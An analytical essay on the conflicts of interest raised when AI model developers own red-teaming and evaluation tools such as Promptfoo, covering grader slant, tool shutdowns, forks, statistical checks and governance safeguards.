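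The main safeguard was the holdout set of 50 problems, which Besiroglu described as unseen by OpenAI and said would allow independent checks. But Epoch AI clarified that it was still finalising the set, so the set wasn't available to check o3's score when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI would also receive the problems, though not the solutions. Withholding the solutions would stop a model from memorising them, but OpenAI could still solve the problems itself or train the model on similar ones.

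OpenAI's competitors didn't have the same access to the problems. Epoch AI could test their models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the problems. Even if OpenAI never trained on the problems, its researchers could study what kinds of mathematics the benchmark tested, which is an advantage when its models are compared with competitors' models.

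A written rule could ban OpenAI from training models on Promptfoo's unreleased attacks or using them to choose which version of a model to release. OpenAI could still use the attacks to find weaknesses, as long as it used other examples to fix those weaknesses. An outside organisation could check compliance by writing its own attacks of the same types and keeping them secret until the test. If an OpenAI model failed 3% of Promptfoo's attacks but 12% of equally difficult secret ones, it would probably have had some training on Promptfoo's. The organisation would need to keep writing new attacks, because OpenAI can see any attack sent to a model on its servers.

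## Updates, staffing and shutdowns

OpenAI employs the people who maintain Promptfoo, so it decides how they spend their time. A testing tool soon goes out of date without maintenance, because new models need new integrations and developers learn to block old attacks. An owner can therefore make a tool worse for some users just by assigning its maintainers to other work.

### How a roadmap favours the owner

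Suppose 12 of Promptfoo's 23 staff moved to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. The other 11 would still have to keep up with every new model, answer the same bug reports and review the same code from volunteers. They would have to put some of this work off, probably beginning with whatever OpenAI's customers hadn't asked for. A fix to the Gemini integration could then wait for months without anyone at OpenAI deciding to harm Google.

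Volunteers can fill only part of the gap. Anyone may write a fix, but a maintainer has to review it before it enters the official version, and a careless change to a security tool can produce false results or expose a user's access keys. If Anthropic's engineers wrote better support for Claude's tools, their work could wait for review behind Frontier's. They could publish their own version, but most users would keep installing the official one.

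The owner also decides where a new feature appears first. OpenAI might add a test for a new type of attack to Frontier in January but not to the free tool until July, if at all. Many open-source companies fund their free software by keeping some features for paying customers, and Promptfoo sold a paid version before OpenAI bought it. But Promptfoo's income from a paying customer didn't depend on which models the customer used, whereas OpenAI earns more if the customer also runs its agents on OpenAI's models.

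The number of Promptfoo staff now working on Frontier isn't public. The maintainers were still adding new Claude models in November 2026, so any move of staff hadn't stopped their work on competitors' models by then.

### When neglect pays

Economists call it foreclosure when a company weakens its competitors by refusing to supply something they need, or by supplying it on worse terms. The company can do this only if the competitors and their customers have no good substitute, and it must also gain more than it loses by doing so.

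Suppose 1,000 companies use a free tool to test a competitor's models, and the tool's owner lets the integration with those models decay. If 20 of the companies switch to the owner's models and each brings in $50,000 of profit a year, the owner gains $1 million. If the owner also sells a red-teaming service that earns $10,000 per customer, losing 100 annoyed customers from that service would cancel the gain. These numbers are invented, but they show why neglecting a free tool is tempting. The owner loses no sales of the tool itself, and a new model customer may be worth much more than a testing customer.

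Promptfoo only partly meets the first condition. Its client code is public and other tools exist, but the attacks its servers supply are harder to replace. If a company's Claude tests stop working, it may blame Promptfoo and keep using Claude, in which case OpenAI gains nothing.

A company can also profit without shutting anyone out, by raising its competitors' costs more than its own. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs". It works only if competitors can't cheaply avoid the extra cost, the cost makes them raise prices or sell less, and the company earns more from the strategy than it spends. If Promptfoo's maintainers neglected its Claude integration, Anthropic might have to pay a few engineers to maintain it. That expense would matter much more to a developer with 30 staff than to Anthropic, so this theory predicts that developers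 with the least money would be harmed most.

Some companies buy a product to discontinue it. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma studied such "killer acquisitions" among drug companies and estimated that they made up roughly 5% to 7% of the purchases in their sample. A purchase like this makes sense only if the product would have taken sales from the buyer's own, protecting those sales is worth more than the product could earn, and nobody else can soon offer a replacement. A shutdown alone is therefore weak evidence that the buyer set out to eliminate a competitor, since it may have wanted only the staff.

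### Humanloop, Neptune and Promptfoo

Model developers have recently absorbed the teams behind several tools, with different results for the tools' users:

| Tool | What happened to the company | What happened to outside users |
|---|---|---|
| Humanloop | Anthropic hired its founders and other staff in August 2025 | Lost access on 8 September 2025 |
| Neptune | OpenAI agreed to buy it in December 2025 | Lost access in March 2026 |
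| Promptfoo | OpenAI agreed to buy it in March 2026 | Still have access |

Humanloop ran a platform on which companies tested and compared language models. Its customers included banks and healthcare providers, according to City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*. In July 2025 Humanloop told customers it would close after entering "a process to be acquired". It stopped billing on 30 July (Humanloop, 2025). On 13 August it told customers to export their data before 8 September, which left anyone who had missed the July notice 26 days to move before everything on the platform became permanently inaccessible.

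Humanloop's notice refers to "our acquisition", but Anthropic told reporters that it had bought neither the company nor its intellectual property. Bowden's *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (2025) describes an "acqui-hire", in which a company takes on another's staff without buying the business. All three founders joined Anthropic. Mind the Product's *Anthropic buys Humanloop talent, spending on data centres to reach $3 trillion* reports that about a dozen engineers and researchers went with them, and that such deals avoid the scrutiny of a full acquisition. If Anthropic's account is right, it never owned the platform and never had to decide whether to close it. Customers still lost the tool because the people who ran it had left.

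The Humanloop deal doesn't look like a killer acquisition, because Humanloop sold no models and closing it removed no competitor to Claude. Anthropic's wish to hire scarce specialists is enough to explain the deal. Tech.co's *Anthropic Acquires Humanloop, Bids to Strengthen Enterprise Strategy* reports that Anthropic's API product lead said the team's "proven experience in AI tooling and evaluation" would be invaluable. Humanloop had raised under $8 million and was already looking for a buyer, so the platform might not have lasted long on its own.

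Neptune fits the foreclosure theory better, though it is less like Promptfoo. Its software shows researchers how thousands of measurements change as a model trains. Neptune's founder wrote in *We are joining OpenAI* (Niedźwiedź, 2025) that the company would wind down its external services within months. OpenAI (2025) planned to build the software deep into its own training systems. Other teams training models therefore lost a tool that OpenAI kept. The harm to them was probably modest, since other companies sell similar software. The two announcements also give a plain reason for the purchase, which is that OpenAI's researchers already worked closely with Neptune and wanted to work with it more.

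Promptfoo most likely stayed open because the buyers wanted different things from the three companies. Neptune is useful to OpenAI even if nobody else can run it, and Anthropic apparently wanted Humanloop's people more than its product. Promptfoo is valuable partly because its many users report bugs, contribute attacks and may later pay for OpenAI's managed service. Shutting it down would also have achieved less, since its code is open and users could have kept running the version they had. Three cases are too few to prove any of this, and OpenAI's reasons could change.

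### The end of OpenAI Evals

OpenAI gave users of its own Evals product much more notice. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI announced the closure on 3 June 2026, with existing tests to become read-only on 31 October and the whole service to shut down on 30 November, 180 days after the announcement. The closure probably went ahead on time. On 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026) described the date as confirmed, and on 1 December, Gonzales's *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (2026) gave the same date. Both relied on OpenAI's schedule, so they are slightly weaker evidence than a statement from OpenAI that the service is off.

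OpenAI recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. It told customers to rebuild their prompts, test cases and scoring rules by hand, and to check any rebuilt grader before relying on it, especially one that uses a model as a judge. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's forum, cboisen complained of being unable to find a button for exporting a test as a ready-to-run Promptfoo file, which the migration guide mentioned at the time. Gonzales warns that a test that never runs can be harder to notice than one that fails, because the release process may still approve the product.

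The move had advantages for customers. A Promptfoo test is a file that they can keep with their own code, run on their own machines and use to test another company's model. Evals was more restrictive. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing* notes that competitors' models worked with the Evals programming interface only if they supported OpenAI's request format. The retirement of Evals also looks like part of a wider reduction in OpenAI's products. OpenAI retired two unrelated products, Agent Builder and a store of reusable prompts, on the same day, and it had begun to phase out customers' own fine-tuning of its models a month earlier.

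The move also gave OpenAI more users for a tool it owns, and some of them may later buy its red-teaming service. The migration guide introduces Promptfoo as "an open-source CLI and library" and doesn't mention there that OpenAI owns it. Readers may therefore take the recommendation for a neutral one. Infobae did, calling Promptfoo an external tool almost nine months after OpenAI agreed to buy it.

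Evals users probably gained overall, because they already depended on OpenAI for their tests and now have software they can inspect and change. The makers of independent testing tools lost out, since they might have won some of these customers if OpenAI had listed several replacements. OpenAI could have removed most of the objection by adding one sentence to the guide about who owns Promptfoo.

### NVIDIA's promises to Hugging Face's users

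Hugging Face hosts more than three million AI models, which anyone can share and most people can download for free. Its evaluation team maintains a testing suite called lighteval and helps others build public rankings, according to its *OpenEvals* page. In early 2026, Hugging Face began showing test results on each model's page. Any user can submit a score, but the model's developer can reject the submission or hide the result (InfoQ, 2026). Whoever owns Hugging Face can change rules like these for every developer on the site.

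On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion, including $1 billion in stock meant to retain staff, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. NVIDIA mainly sells chips, but it has also released more than 500 models on Hugging Face. The conflict of interest therefore covers both models and the hardware they run on.

NVIDIA made more specific promises about Hugging Face than OpenAI did about Promptfoo. It said Hugging Face would support models "from every model builder", work with several cloud services and types of chip, and never require anyone to use NVIDIA's hardware. These promises rule out shutting competitors out entirely, but they would still allow NVIDIA to give itself smaller advantages. For example, it could arrange for models on the site to run fastest on its own chips, a possibility that social media users raised, according to The Indian Express'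 *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

In Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*, NVIDIA executive Justin Boitano argues that the company has good commercial reasons to stay neutral, because more developers will join Hugging Face only if they trust it and can run their models anywhere. NVIDIA's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, is a precedent in its favour. Barchart reported that the plan after the purchase was to publish the software's code and make it work with more hardware.

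Estrada (2026), however, calculates that NVIDIA is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue, and concludes that NVIDIA values the company's position in open-source AI more than its present business. NVIDIA could recover the price by making the site much bigger, which would give it a reason to keep developers' trust, or by steering some of the site's users towards its chips. HotHardware's *It's Official* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA in 2025 and called concentrated power the biggest risk in AI.

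NVIDIA hasn't yet had a chance to keep or break its promises, because it doesn't expect to complete the purchase until the first half of 2027, and the US Justice Department is asking how the deal would affect competition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who made the promises in a blog post, resigned in November 2026, so Hugging Face's users were briefly relying on promises from someone who no longer ran NVIDIA. Delangue responded that Hugging Face would "keep fighting for open-source AI", as Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports. Huang returned to the job later that month, according to The Straits Times' *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia*.

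### Retiring a grader or a benchmark

An owner can change test results without changing the tool itself, by retiring something the tool depends on. OpenAI is scheduled to remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. GPT-5 was still Promptfoo's documented default for red-teaming in November. If the travel agency's failure rate rises from 4% to 7% after the change, its chatbot may be just as safe as before, and the rise may be due to the new model being better at attacking it.

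Every tool that uses an OpenAI grader has this problem, whoever owns it. But OpenAI chooses both the retirement date and Promptfoo's next default, so it could warn users and publish results from the two graders side by side. Users who want to compare results over time can regrade some old answers with the new grader before OpenAI retires the old one.

OpenAI has also withdrawn its support from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark used across the industry. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI curated the set in 2024 by having programmers screen an older benchmark for faulty problems. On 23 February 2026, it published an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

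The auditors examined 138 of the set's 500 problems (27.6%), choosing ones that models often failed. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. The rate is probably lower among the other 362, because faulty tests are one reason models fail. But 82 faulty problems are enough to change which of two models ranks higher when their scores are a few points apart. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which would raise their scores without making them better at programming.

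Epoch AI, which created the FrontierMath benchmark, rated this one "Flawed" on 3 September 2026. The rating supports OpenAI's conclusion about the benchmark's faults, but it is not a second audit of the same 138 problems. Other programmers could carry out that audit because the problems and their tests are public, but nobody outside OpenAI could audit an attack that the maintainers of Promptfoo removed from its servers.

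A developer has an obvious motive to retire a test on which a competitor is ahead, so its choice of replacement can help show whether it acted on that motive. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI, in which Meta has a large stake. A developer that wanted a test it could control would be unlikely to choose that one. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, about five months after making it. That was reasonable if it had found faults in the new test too, but anyone who had followed its advice had to switch again, and scores from before, during and after the recommendation can't be compared.

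OpenAI had less power over SWE-bench Verified than over Evals. It could stop using the benchmark and advise others to do the same, but Anthropic and Google could keep publishing their scores. Evals users could not keep using the service once OpenAI turned off the servers.

### The case for ownership

One benefit of ownership by a model developer is money. A rich owner can pay for servers and engineers through years without profit. Hugging Face hopes to grow from 18 million developers to 100 million, which would be hard to fund on about $150 million a year. Money can also help keep staff. Humanloop's customers lost their platform because of staff departures, even though no model developer had bought it, and the $1 billion that NVIDIA set aside for Hugging Face's staff is meant to prevent similar departures.

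Engineers inside a model developer, unlike outsiders, can also ask the people who trained a model why an attack works, or try a new attack on models that aren't yet public. Neptune's staff had already built software with OpenAI's researchers before the sale, and expected to do more once they joined the company. Similar access should help Promptfoo develop better attacks, and competitors' customers would benefit too if those attacks were added to the free tool.

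The largest benefit may be that more companies test their products at all. Many that would never install a separate red-teaming tool might run one that came with the platform they already used. Suppose 100 companies' products each have the same number of weaknesses. An independent tool that finds 80% of the weaknesses in each product it tests, but is used by only 30 companies, would find 24% of the total. A built-in tool that finds 60% but is used by 90 companies would find 54%.

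This argument is strongest for a company that has already chosen its model and wants to find its own mistakes. It is much weaker for a company choosing between two developers' models, because more testing doesn't correct a slanted comparison.

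## Whether users can detect a slant and switch tools

One reply to all these worries is that Promptfoo's code is public. Users can check it for a slant, and if they find one they can make a fork, an independent copy that other people develop. AI Productivity, a website about AI software, predicted that "the community will fork it fast" if the tool began to favour OpenAI's products.

The reply works well against crude changes. GitHub records the date and author of every change to the public code, so a maintainer who rewrote a grading rubric to suit GPT's style would leave evidence. But someone has to read the long record. Promptfoo's project page listed 8,187 changes in April 2026, and a user's copy from August listed 8,699, an increase of about four a day. Changes on Promptfoo's servers leave no public record.

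### What the licence gives users

The standard wording of the MIT licence, which Moss (2026), in *License*, applies to an unrelated program, lets anyone copy, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A security firm could take Promptfoo's code, make Claude the default grader and sell the result. OpenAI could put later versions under a stricter licence, but users would keep their rights to the versions it had already published.

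The licence grants no rights to Promptfoo's name. Most users install the tool by typing "promptfoo" into a package manager, a program that fetches software from a public library. In May 2025, Promptfoo's package page listed only three collaborator accounts, two with user names matching the founders'. A fork would need a new name, and automated scripts at thousands of companies would keep installing OpenAI's version until someone edited them.

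The licence also does not require anyone to work on a fork. In the seven months to January 2026, every monthly summary in Promptfoo's release notes listed new attacks or new ways to deliver them. A fork would start with the same published attacks as the original and fall further behind each month unless its backers hired people to write more.

A fork's biggest loss would be the servers. Without them, it would have only 42 of the 157 attack types and would lose some of the adaptive strategies, such as Hydra, which Promptfoo added in November 2025. A fork could keep sending requests to those servers for as long as OpenAI allowed it, but it would depend on the company its users wanted to leave.

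Promptfoo tells users that hosted generation "produces significantly better attacks than local models, while grading works well locally". It gives no measurements, and it has a commercial reason to recommend its own service. The claim is still plausible, because a small model on a laptop is likely to write weaker attacks than a large one with instructions that specialists have refined for years. But a fork's maintainers could pay for a leading model from another developer instead of using a small one, if that developer allowed its model to write attacks.

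If Promptfoo is right, users can avoid a slanted grader much more easily than a slanted set of attacks, because they can replace the grader today without forking anything.

### Two forks that succeeded

Companies use Terraform to set up servers and other cloud services from a written description. In 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, replaced the tool's open-source licence with a more restrictive one. Opponents started a fork, later named OpenTofu, and four companies soon pledged the equivalent of 14 full-time engineers, according to LWN's *OpenTF Announces Fork of Terraform*. By the official launch, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, reported a commitment of at least 18 full-time developers for at least five years. Some of Promptfoo's 23 staff worked in sales and operations, so a Promptfoo fork with as much backing as OpenTofu would have about as many developers as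 Promptfoo itself.

OpenTofu also had to replace a hosted service. Terraform uses add-ons called providers, which it downloads from an online registry. Each provider manages one company's cloud services. The Linux Foundation's *OpenTofu Release Candidate Is Out, GA Set for Jan 10th* describes how the fork's developers built their own registry and set it to check automatically for updates. The production version of OpenTofu came out on 10 January 2024, after four months of work by more than 60 developers, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenTofu Announces General Availability* (2024). A year later the registry had about 4,000 providers, according to an OpenTofu developer in SE Radio's *Christian Mesh on OpenTofu* (2025).

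This is the closest precedent for replacing Promptfoo's servers. The OpenTofu developers had an easier job, though, because a registry is a catalogue and HashiCorp maintained only a few of the large providers in it. Promptfoo runs its own unpublished attack generators on its servers, and a fork would have to write these from scratch.

The other fork, Valkey, began in March 2024, when the company behind Redis, a database many websites use for fast access to data, dropped its open-source licence. Lorusso (2025), in *Forking Ahead*, reports that the founding contributors came from Amazon's cloud business, Ericsson, Oracle and Google, and that nearly 50 companies were contributing a year later. Some of the necessary expertise was already outside Redis. Madelyn Olson, an Amazon engineer who had worked on Redis since 2018 and was one of its maintainers, became one of Valkey's main architects (The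 Stack, *Valkey's now seeing 1m container pulls a week*). Techzine's *Valkey, the open source Redis fork built for true community governance* explains that applications using only the open-source Redis commands could switch without any changes.

Forks usually decline soon after they begin, but RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey, a fork of Redis, hadn't. Its developers had made changes slightly faster than Redis's in all but two months of the previous year. Amazon and Google are clients of RedMonk, a research firm, but others can check its figures against the public code. Redis returned to an open-source licence a little over a year after dropping its previous one. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that competition from Valkey had some influence.

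Both forks had paid engineers from companies whose businesses depended on the software, and both followed a public event that affected every commercial user at once. A slant in a testing tool might never produce such an event. If Promptfoo's Claude tests slowly got worse, only some users would notice, and they would disagree about the cause. Promptfoo's core maintainers also work for OpenAI, so a fork would probably have to begin without them. *OpenAI buys Promptfoo*, a commentary by the software vendor TinyFish, puts the number of contributors at 248 and argues that a fork can't easily take them along.

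### Forking Promptfoo or leaving it

Nobody appears to maintain a serious fork of Promptfoo. GitHub has personal copies, but these take a single click to make, and at least one still has OpenAI's front page unchanged. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which compares 16 tools as of 9 November, doesn't list a fork. This doesn't show that a fork would fail, because OpenAI has kept the licence and continued to support competitors' models, so users have had little reason to start one.

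Anthropic and Google have the engineers to build a fork and a motive to pay for it. But a fork that Anthropic ran would have the same conflict of interest in reverse, and OpenAI's customers would have good reason to distrust it. Security companies would be more neutral backers, but some of them have been buying tools of their own. Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and CrowdStrike agreed a year later to buy Dreadnode, another red-teaming company.

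Most dissatisfied users would find it easier to change tools. Agent Security Index lists nine open-source alternatives, but four of the five tools with the most GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) belong to companies that develop models: Promptfoo, NVIDIA's garak, Tencent's A.I.G and Microsoft's PyRIT. The exception is Giskard. Someone who leaves Promptfoo because of OpenAI's interests may therefore end up with a tool that NVIDIA or Microsoft owns.

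Switching away from Promptfoo also takes work. A company that has used it for a year has test files in its format, grading guidance that staff have corrected by hand, and a record of past results. OpenAI warned customers leaving its Evals product that some scores may not match across systems, and the same applies to customers leaving Promptfoo. The company would have to run both tools for a while to find out whether a change in its failure rate came from its chatbot or from the switch.

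### Four checks for a slant

Users can look for a slant without leaving the tool. Each check can find some problems and will miss others:

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an old version and its saved attacks | Changes that arrive with an update | A slant that was already there |
| Regrade the same answers with another company's model | A grader that favours one company | Weak or missing attacks, and mistakes both graders make |
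| Have people label a sample | Grading mistakes, including those that several graders share | Weak or missing attacks, and rare mistakes if the sample is small |
| Repeat the test with another tool | Attacks or model features that Promptfoo handles badly | Attacks that neither tool contains |

To keep an old version, the user installs a numbered release instead of the latest one and saves the attacks it generates. Promptfoo recommends in its instructions rerunning saved attacks and generating new ones only when the set-up has to change. Because the tool may reuse stored results, the user should also switch off the cache with an option listed in Promptfoo's *Command line*. When an update arrives, the travel agency can run both versions against the same unchanged chatbot in the same week.

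Keeping an old version of Promptfoo doesn't prevent changes on its servers. Hydra, for example, needs those servers during the run, so OpenAI could change how Hydra attacks without releasing a new version. Hosted grading is easier to monitor. The agency can save 200 answers and have the same answers graded again every month. If the verdicts shift by more than the grader's usual inconsistency, the grader or its instructions must have changed.

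Regrading takes a little more work in the free version. Promptfoo's notes for July 2025 list an enterprise feature that regrades an old scan without rerunning it. A user of the free tool can export the answers to a file and send them to another model with a short script. The new grader needs the same rubric and description of the chatbot, because otherwise differences in the grades could come from the instructions rather than the grader.

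People who label answers shouldn't know which model wrote them or how the grader marked them. They also need to read some of the answers the grader passed, because these include the failures it missed. In the earlier example of a grader that favoured its owner's model, 30 of that model's 910 passes were missed failures, so a sample of 100 passes will contain about three. The grader missed only five of the competitor's failures, so a sample of the same size will probably contain none. A difference of three to none is too small to be reliable evidence of a slant.

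Garak is a reasonable second tool for testing a model directly. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) gives instructions for developers. Inspect is more neutral, because its developer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), doesn't sell models. UK AISI's *Model Providers* lists built-in support for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and others. But Inspect is a general framework, so the user has to supply most of the attacks.

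A neutral tool can still treat companies' models differently. Inspect has an optional setting that passes a request Claude has refused to another Claude model, and it works only through Anthropic's interface. A user who compared Claude with an OpenAI model while this setting was on would be testing two Claude models against one OpenAI model.

Different tools send different attacks, so their failure rates aren't comparable. A 10% failure rate in Promptfoo and a 13% rate in garak isn't by itself a sign of a slant. The results are more informative if each tool rates a different model as safer against the same type of attack. The user can then read the test conversations to see whether one tool cut off the answers, failed to run a model's tools or used a much weaker attack.

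### How many tests a user needs

Small slants are hard to separate from chance. Suppose the travel agency's chatbot failed 10% of attacks under the old version of Promptfoo and fails 13% under the new one. The agency wants to know whether the difference is real. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a difference that does exist. The number of tests needed for each version is then roughly:

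n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) ÷ (0.13 − 0.10)² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much each failure rate varies by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference between the rates. Because the difference is squared, detecting one half as large takes about four times as many tests.

The agency would therefore need about 3,540 tests in all. Ten plugins at the default of five tests each produce 50 basic attacks, so the agency would have to repeat that run about 35 times with each version. The free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, according to Agent Security Index, and Promptfoo counts every request to the target as a probe. If each attack took ten turns of conversation, the comparison would use about three and a half months' allowance.

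With 200 tests per version, the agency would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 13%. It could reliably detect only roughly a doubling, from 10% to 20%. These numbers are optimistic because the formula treats every test as independent. Twenty disguised versions of one forbidden request tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 20 different requests.

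Regrading needs far fewer tests because both graders mark the same answers. When two versions of a tool generate separate sets of attacks, one set may be harder by luck, and the sample has to be large enough to outweigh that luck. With regrading there is only one set, and the only answers that matter are those on which the graders disagree. Suppose they mark the agency's answers like this:

| | Other grader passes | Other grader fails |
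|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo's grader passes | 86% | 4% |
| Promptfoo's grader fails | 1% | 9% |

Promptfoo's grader fails 10% of the answers and the other grader fails 13%, the same gap as before. The graders disagree on only 5% of the answers, and in four-fifths of those cases Promptfoo's grader passes the answer and the other fails it. About 430 answers are enough to detect the gap with the same power. More answers are needed if the graders disagree more often. If they disagreed on 10% of the answers and the gap was still three points, the agency would need about 870.

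A gap between two graders' scores may only mean that one grader is stricter with every model. To find favouritism, the user has to regrade answers from two companies' models and compare the gaps. Suppose the graders mark GPT's answers as in the table, but disagree on only 2% of Claude's answers, equally often in each direction. The user would need about 600 answers from each model to detect this slant.

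The result would not show which grader was wrong. Promptfoo's grader might be too lenient with GPT, or the other grader too harsh. But the two would disagree on only about 42 of the 1,200 answers, which a person could read in an afternoon. If people agreed with the stricter grader on most of the disputed GPT answers, that would be good evidence that Promptfoo's grader favoured GPT.

A small company can therefore afford to check the grader but usually can't detect a small change in the attacks. A company testing its own chatbot seldom needs an exact failure rate, though. A flaw that leaks even one booking is worth fixing whether the true rate is 10% or 13%. Precision matters more when a company is choosing between two models with similar scores, and a small company making such a choice should treat a gap of a few points as a tie.

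### Attacks nobody wrote

None of these statistics show how a model handles an attack that is missing from the test. If neither Promptfoo nor garak includes a certain attack, even 100,000 tests will produce no failures from it, and the graders and the people checking them will have no responses to it to mark.

OpenAI has at least one red-teaming model that Promptfoo users can't run. In July 2026 it described GPT-Red, which it had trained to attack its own models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that GPT-Red found a kind of attack OpenAI's team had never seen, and that OpenAI considers the model too dangerous to release. Withholding GPT-Red is reasonable for safety, because criminals could use it too, but it means OpenAI can protect its models against attacks that its customers and competitors can't generate themselves.

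It isn't public whether Promptfoo's servers use anything from GPT-Red. If they don't, the omission could hurt OpenAI in comparisons, because Promptfoo's results wouldn't show how well OpenAI's models resist those attacks. A missing attack favours whichever model would have failed it, and users can't tell which model that is.

Users can estimate how many weaknesses their tools miss by comparing what two of them find. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. Suppose Promptfoo finds 40 weaknesses in a chatbot, another tool finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. Promptfoo has then found two-thirds of the weaknesses the other tool found. If it has also found two-thirds of all the weaknesses, the total is about 60. The two tools have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain undetected.

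The estimate assumes, probably wrongly, that the tools search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Tool makers read the same research and copy the same published attacks, so their tools find more of the same weaknesses than they would by chance, and the real number of missed weaknesses is probably higher than 10. The calculation also leaves out attacks that no tool maker has thought of.

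People who don't start from the tool's list have a better chance of finding such attacks. The travel agency could hire an outside tester who hasn't seen the Promptfoo report, or ask its own staff how they would trick the chatbot into revealing a booking. It can then add any attack that works to Promptfoo as a custom test, which stays in the agency's own files whatever OpenAI does with the attack library.

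## Ways to separate the tool from its owner

Users can replace a grader or add their own attacks, but OpenAI still makes most of the decisions about Promptfoo. It could disclose its interest without giving up any control. To limit its influence over those decisions, it could promise equal treatment, separate Promptfoo's staff from the model business, give outsiders votes, or hand the tool to an independent steward.

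Inspection and financial benchmarking both have detailed rules for this problem. The international standard ISO/IEC 17020 applies to organisations that inspect things like lifts and pressure vessels. In 2013 IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published its *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* for organisations that calculate interest rates and price indices. It wrote them after the LIBOR scandal, in which banks submitted false estimates of their borrowing costs, partly to help their own traders. Those banks, like OpenAI, had a stake in a measurement that other people relied on. Neither set of rules covers software that customers run themselves, so both apply to Promptfoo only by analogy.

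### Disclosure

OpenAI could disclose its ownership of Promptfoo everywhere the tool appears, including in every test report. Each report could also name the models that wrote the attacks and graded the answers, and list any settings that differed between targets. A buyer reading the travel agency's report would then learn that a GPT model had graded a chatbot built on Claude.

Under IOSCO's third principle, an organisation that runs a benchmark should tell users, as well as regulators, about conflicts that arise from its ownership or control. OpenAI's guide for former Evals customers would not meet this standard because it recommends Promptfoo without naming its owner.

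Disclosure would take OpenAI a few hours. It wouldn't need ordinary enforcement, because any reader can see whether the statement is there. But people are bad at correcting for a conflict they know about. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in a 2005 study in which participants guessed how much money was in jars of coins, with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they gave even higher estimates, and the participants didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

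A security team that learns a test used a GPT grader can add a second grader, but a buyer who sees only a summary can't do much with that information, because it doesn't show the direction or size of any bias in the result.

### Promises of equal treatment

Promptfoo's founders promised to support a range of providers, but that promise was too vague to enforce. A more useful one would include dates and numbers. For example, OpenAI could commit to supporting every major developer's new models within seven days of release, as long as the developer provides access. It could also promise to give all developers new attacks on the same day, and to publish a list of the default settings that differ between companies' models, with the reason for each difference.

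Keeping these promises would take some staff time and end OpenAI's head start on new attacks. Users and journalists could check the dates against Promptfoo's public release history, but they could only complain about a breach. An enterprise customer could enforce the promises if its contract included them, but Anthropic and Google, which would lose most from unequal treatment, wouldn't be parties to that contract.

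OpenAI could also keep such a promise and still treat competitors worse. For example, it might meet the seven-day deadline with an integration that lets a new Gemini model answer questions but not use tools. Identical settings can also be unfair, because a single output limit would cut off the models that reason longest. The list of differences is therefore more useful than a rule forbidding them.

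Under IOSCO's twelfth principle, a benchmark's administrator should explain a proposed material change to its method, give notice and let users comment. For Promptfoo, the equivalent changes would be a new default grader, new severity ratings or the removal of an attack.

The notice rule shouldn't cover new attacks. A month's notice would delay a test that users need and give every developer time to train its models against the attack before anyone measured how well they resisted it.

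### Barriers inside OpenAI

To keep its sales staff from looking at test data, OpenAI would need barriers between Promptfoo's staff and the people who train, price and sell OpenAI's models, because promises about the product don't prevent that access.

Under IOSCO's third principle, staff who produce a benchmark should have separate reporting lines where appropriate, the administrator should control the information they exchange with colleagues who have a conflicting interest, and their pay shouldn't depend on the benchmark's level. At OpenAI, this would mean that only Promptfoo's staff could see hosted test records, and that none of them earned a bonus for a good GPT result or a Frontier sale. Any who hold OpenAI shares would still gain when its models sell well.

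ISO/IEC 17020 is stricter about where an inspector sits in a company. Its 2012 edition has three types of inspection body:

| Type | Position | Whom it inspects for | Closest equivalent among testing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Independent of the companies that make, sell, own or use the items | Anyone | A tool whose steward has no ties to a model developer |
| B | A separate part of a company that makes or uses the items | Only its own company | An OpenAI team that tests only for OpenAI |
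| C | An identifiable part of such a company, but not necessarily a separate one | Its own company and others | Promptfoo |

A type A body can't share owners with a manufacturer of the items it inspects unless those owners can't influence the result. Types B and C are legitimate, but customers know they are less independent. A type C body must keep responsibility for inspection separate from its other work, and the same person normally can't both make an item and inspect it. By that rule, an engineer who helped train a GPT model couldn't write the criteria for grading it.

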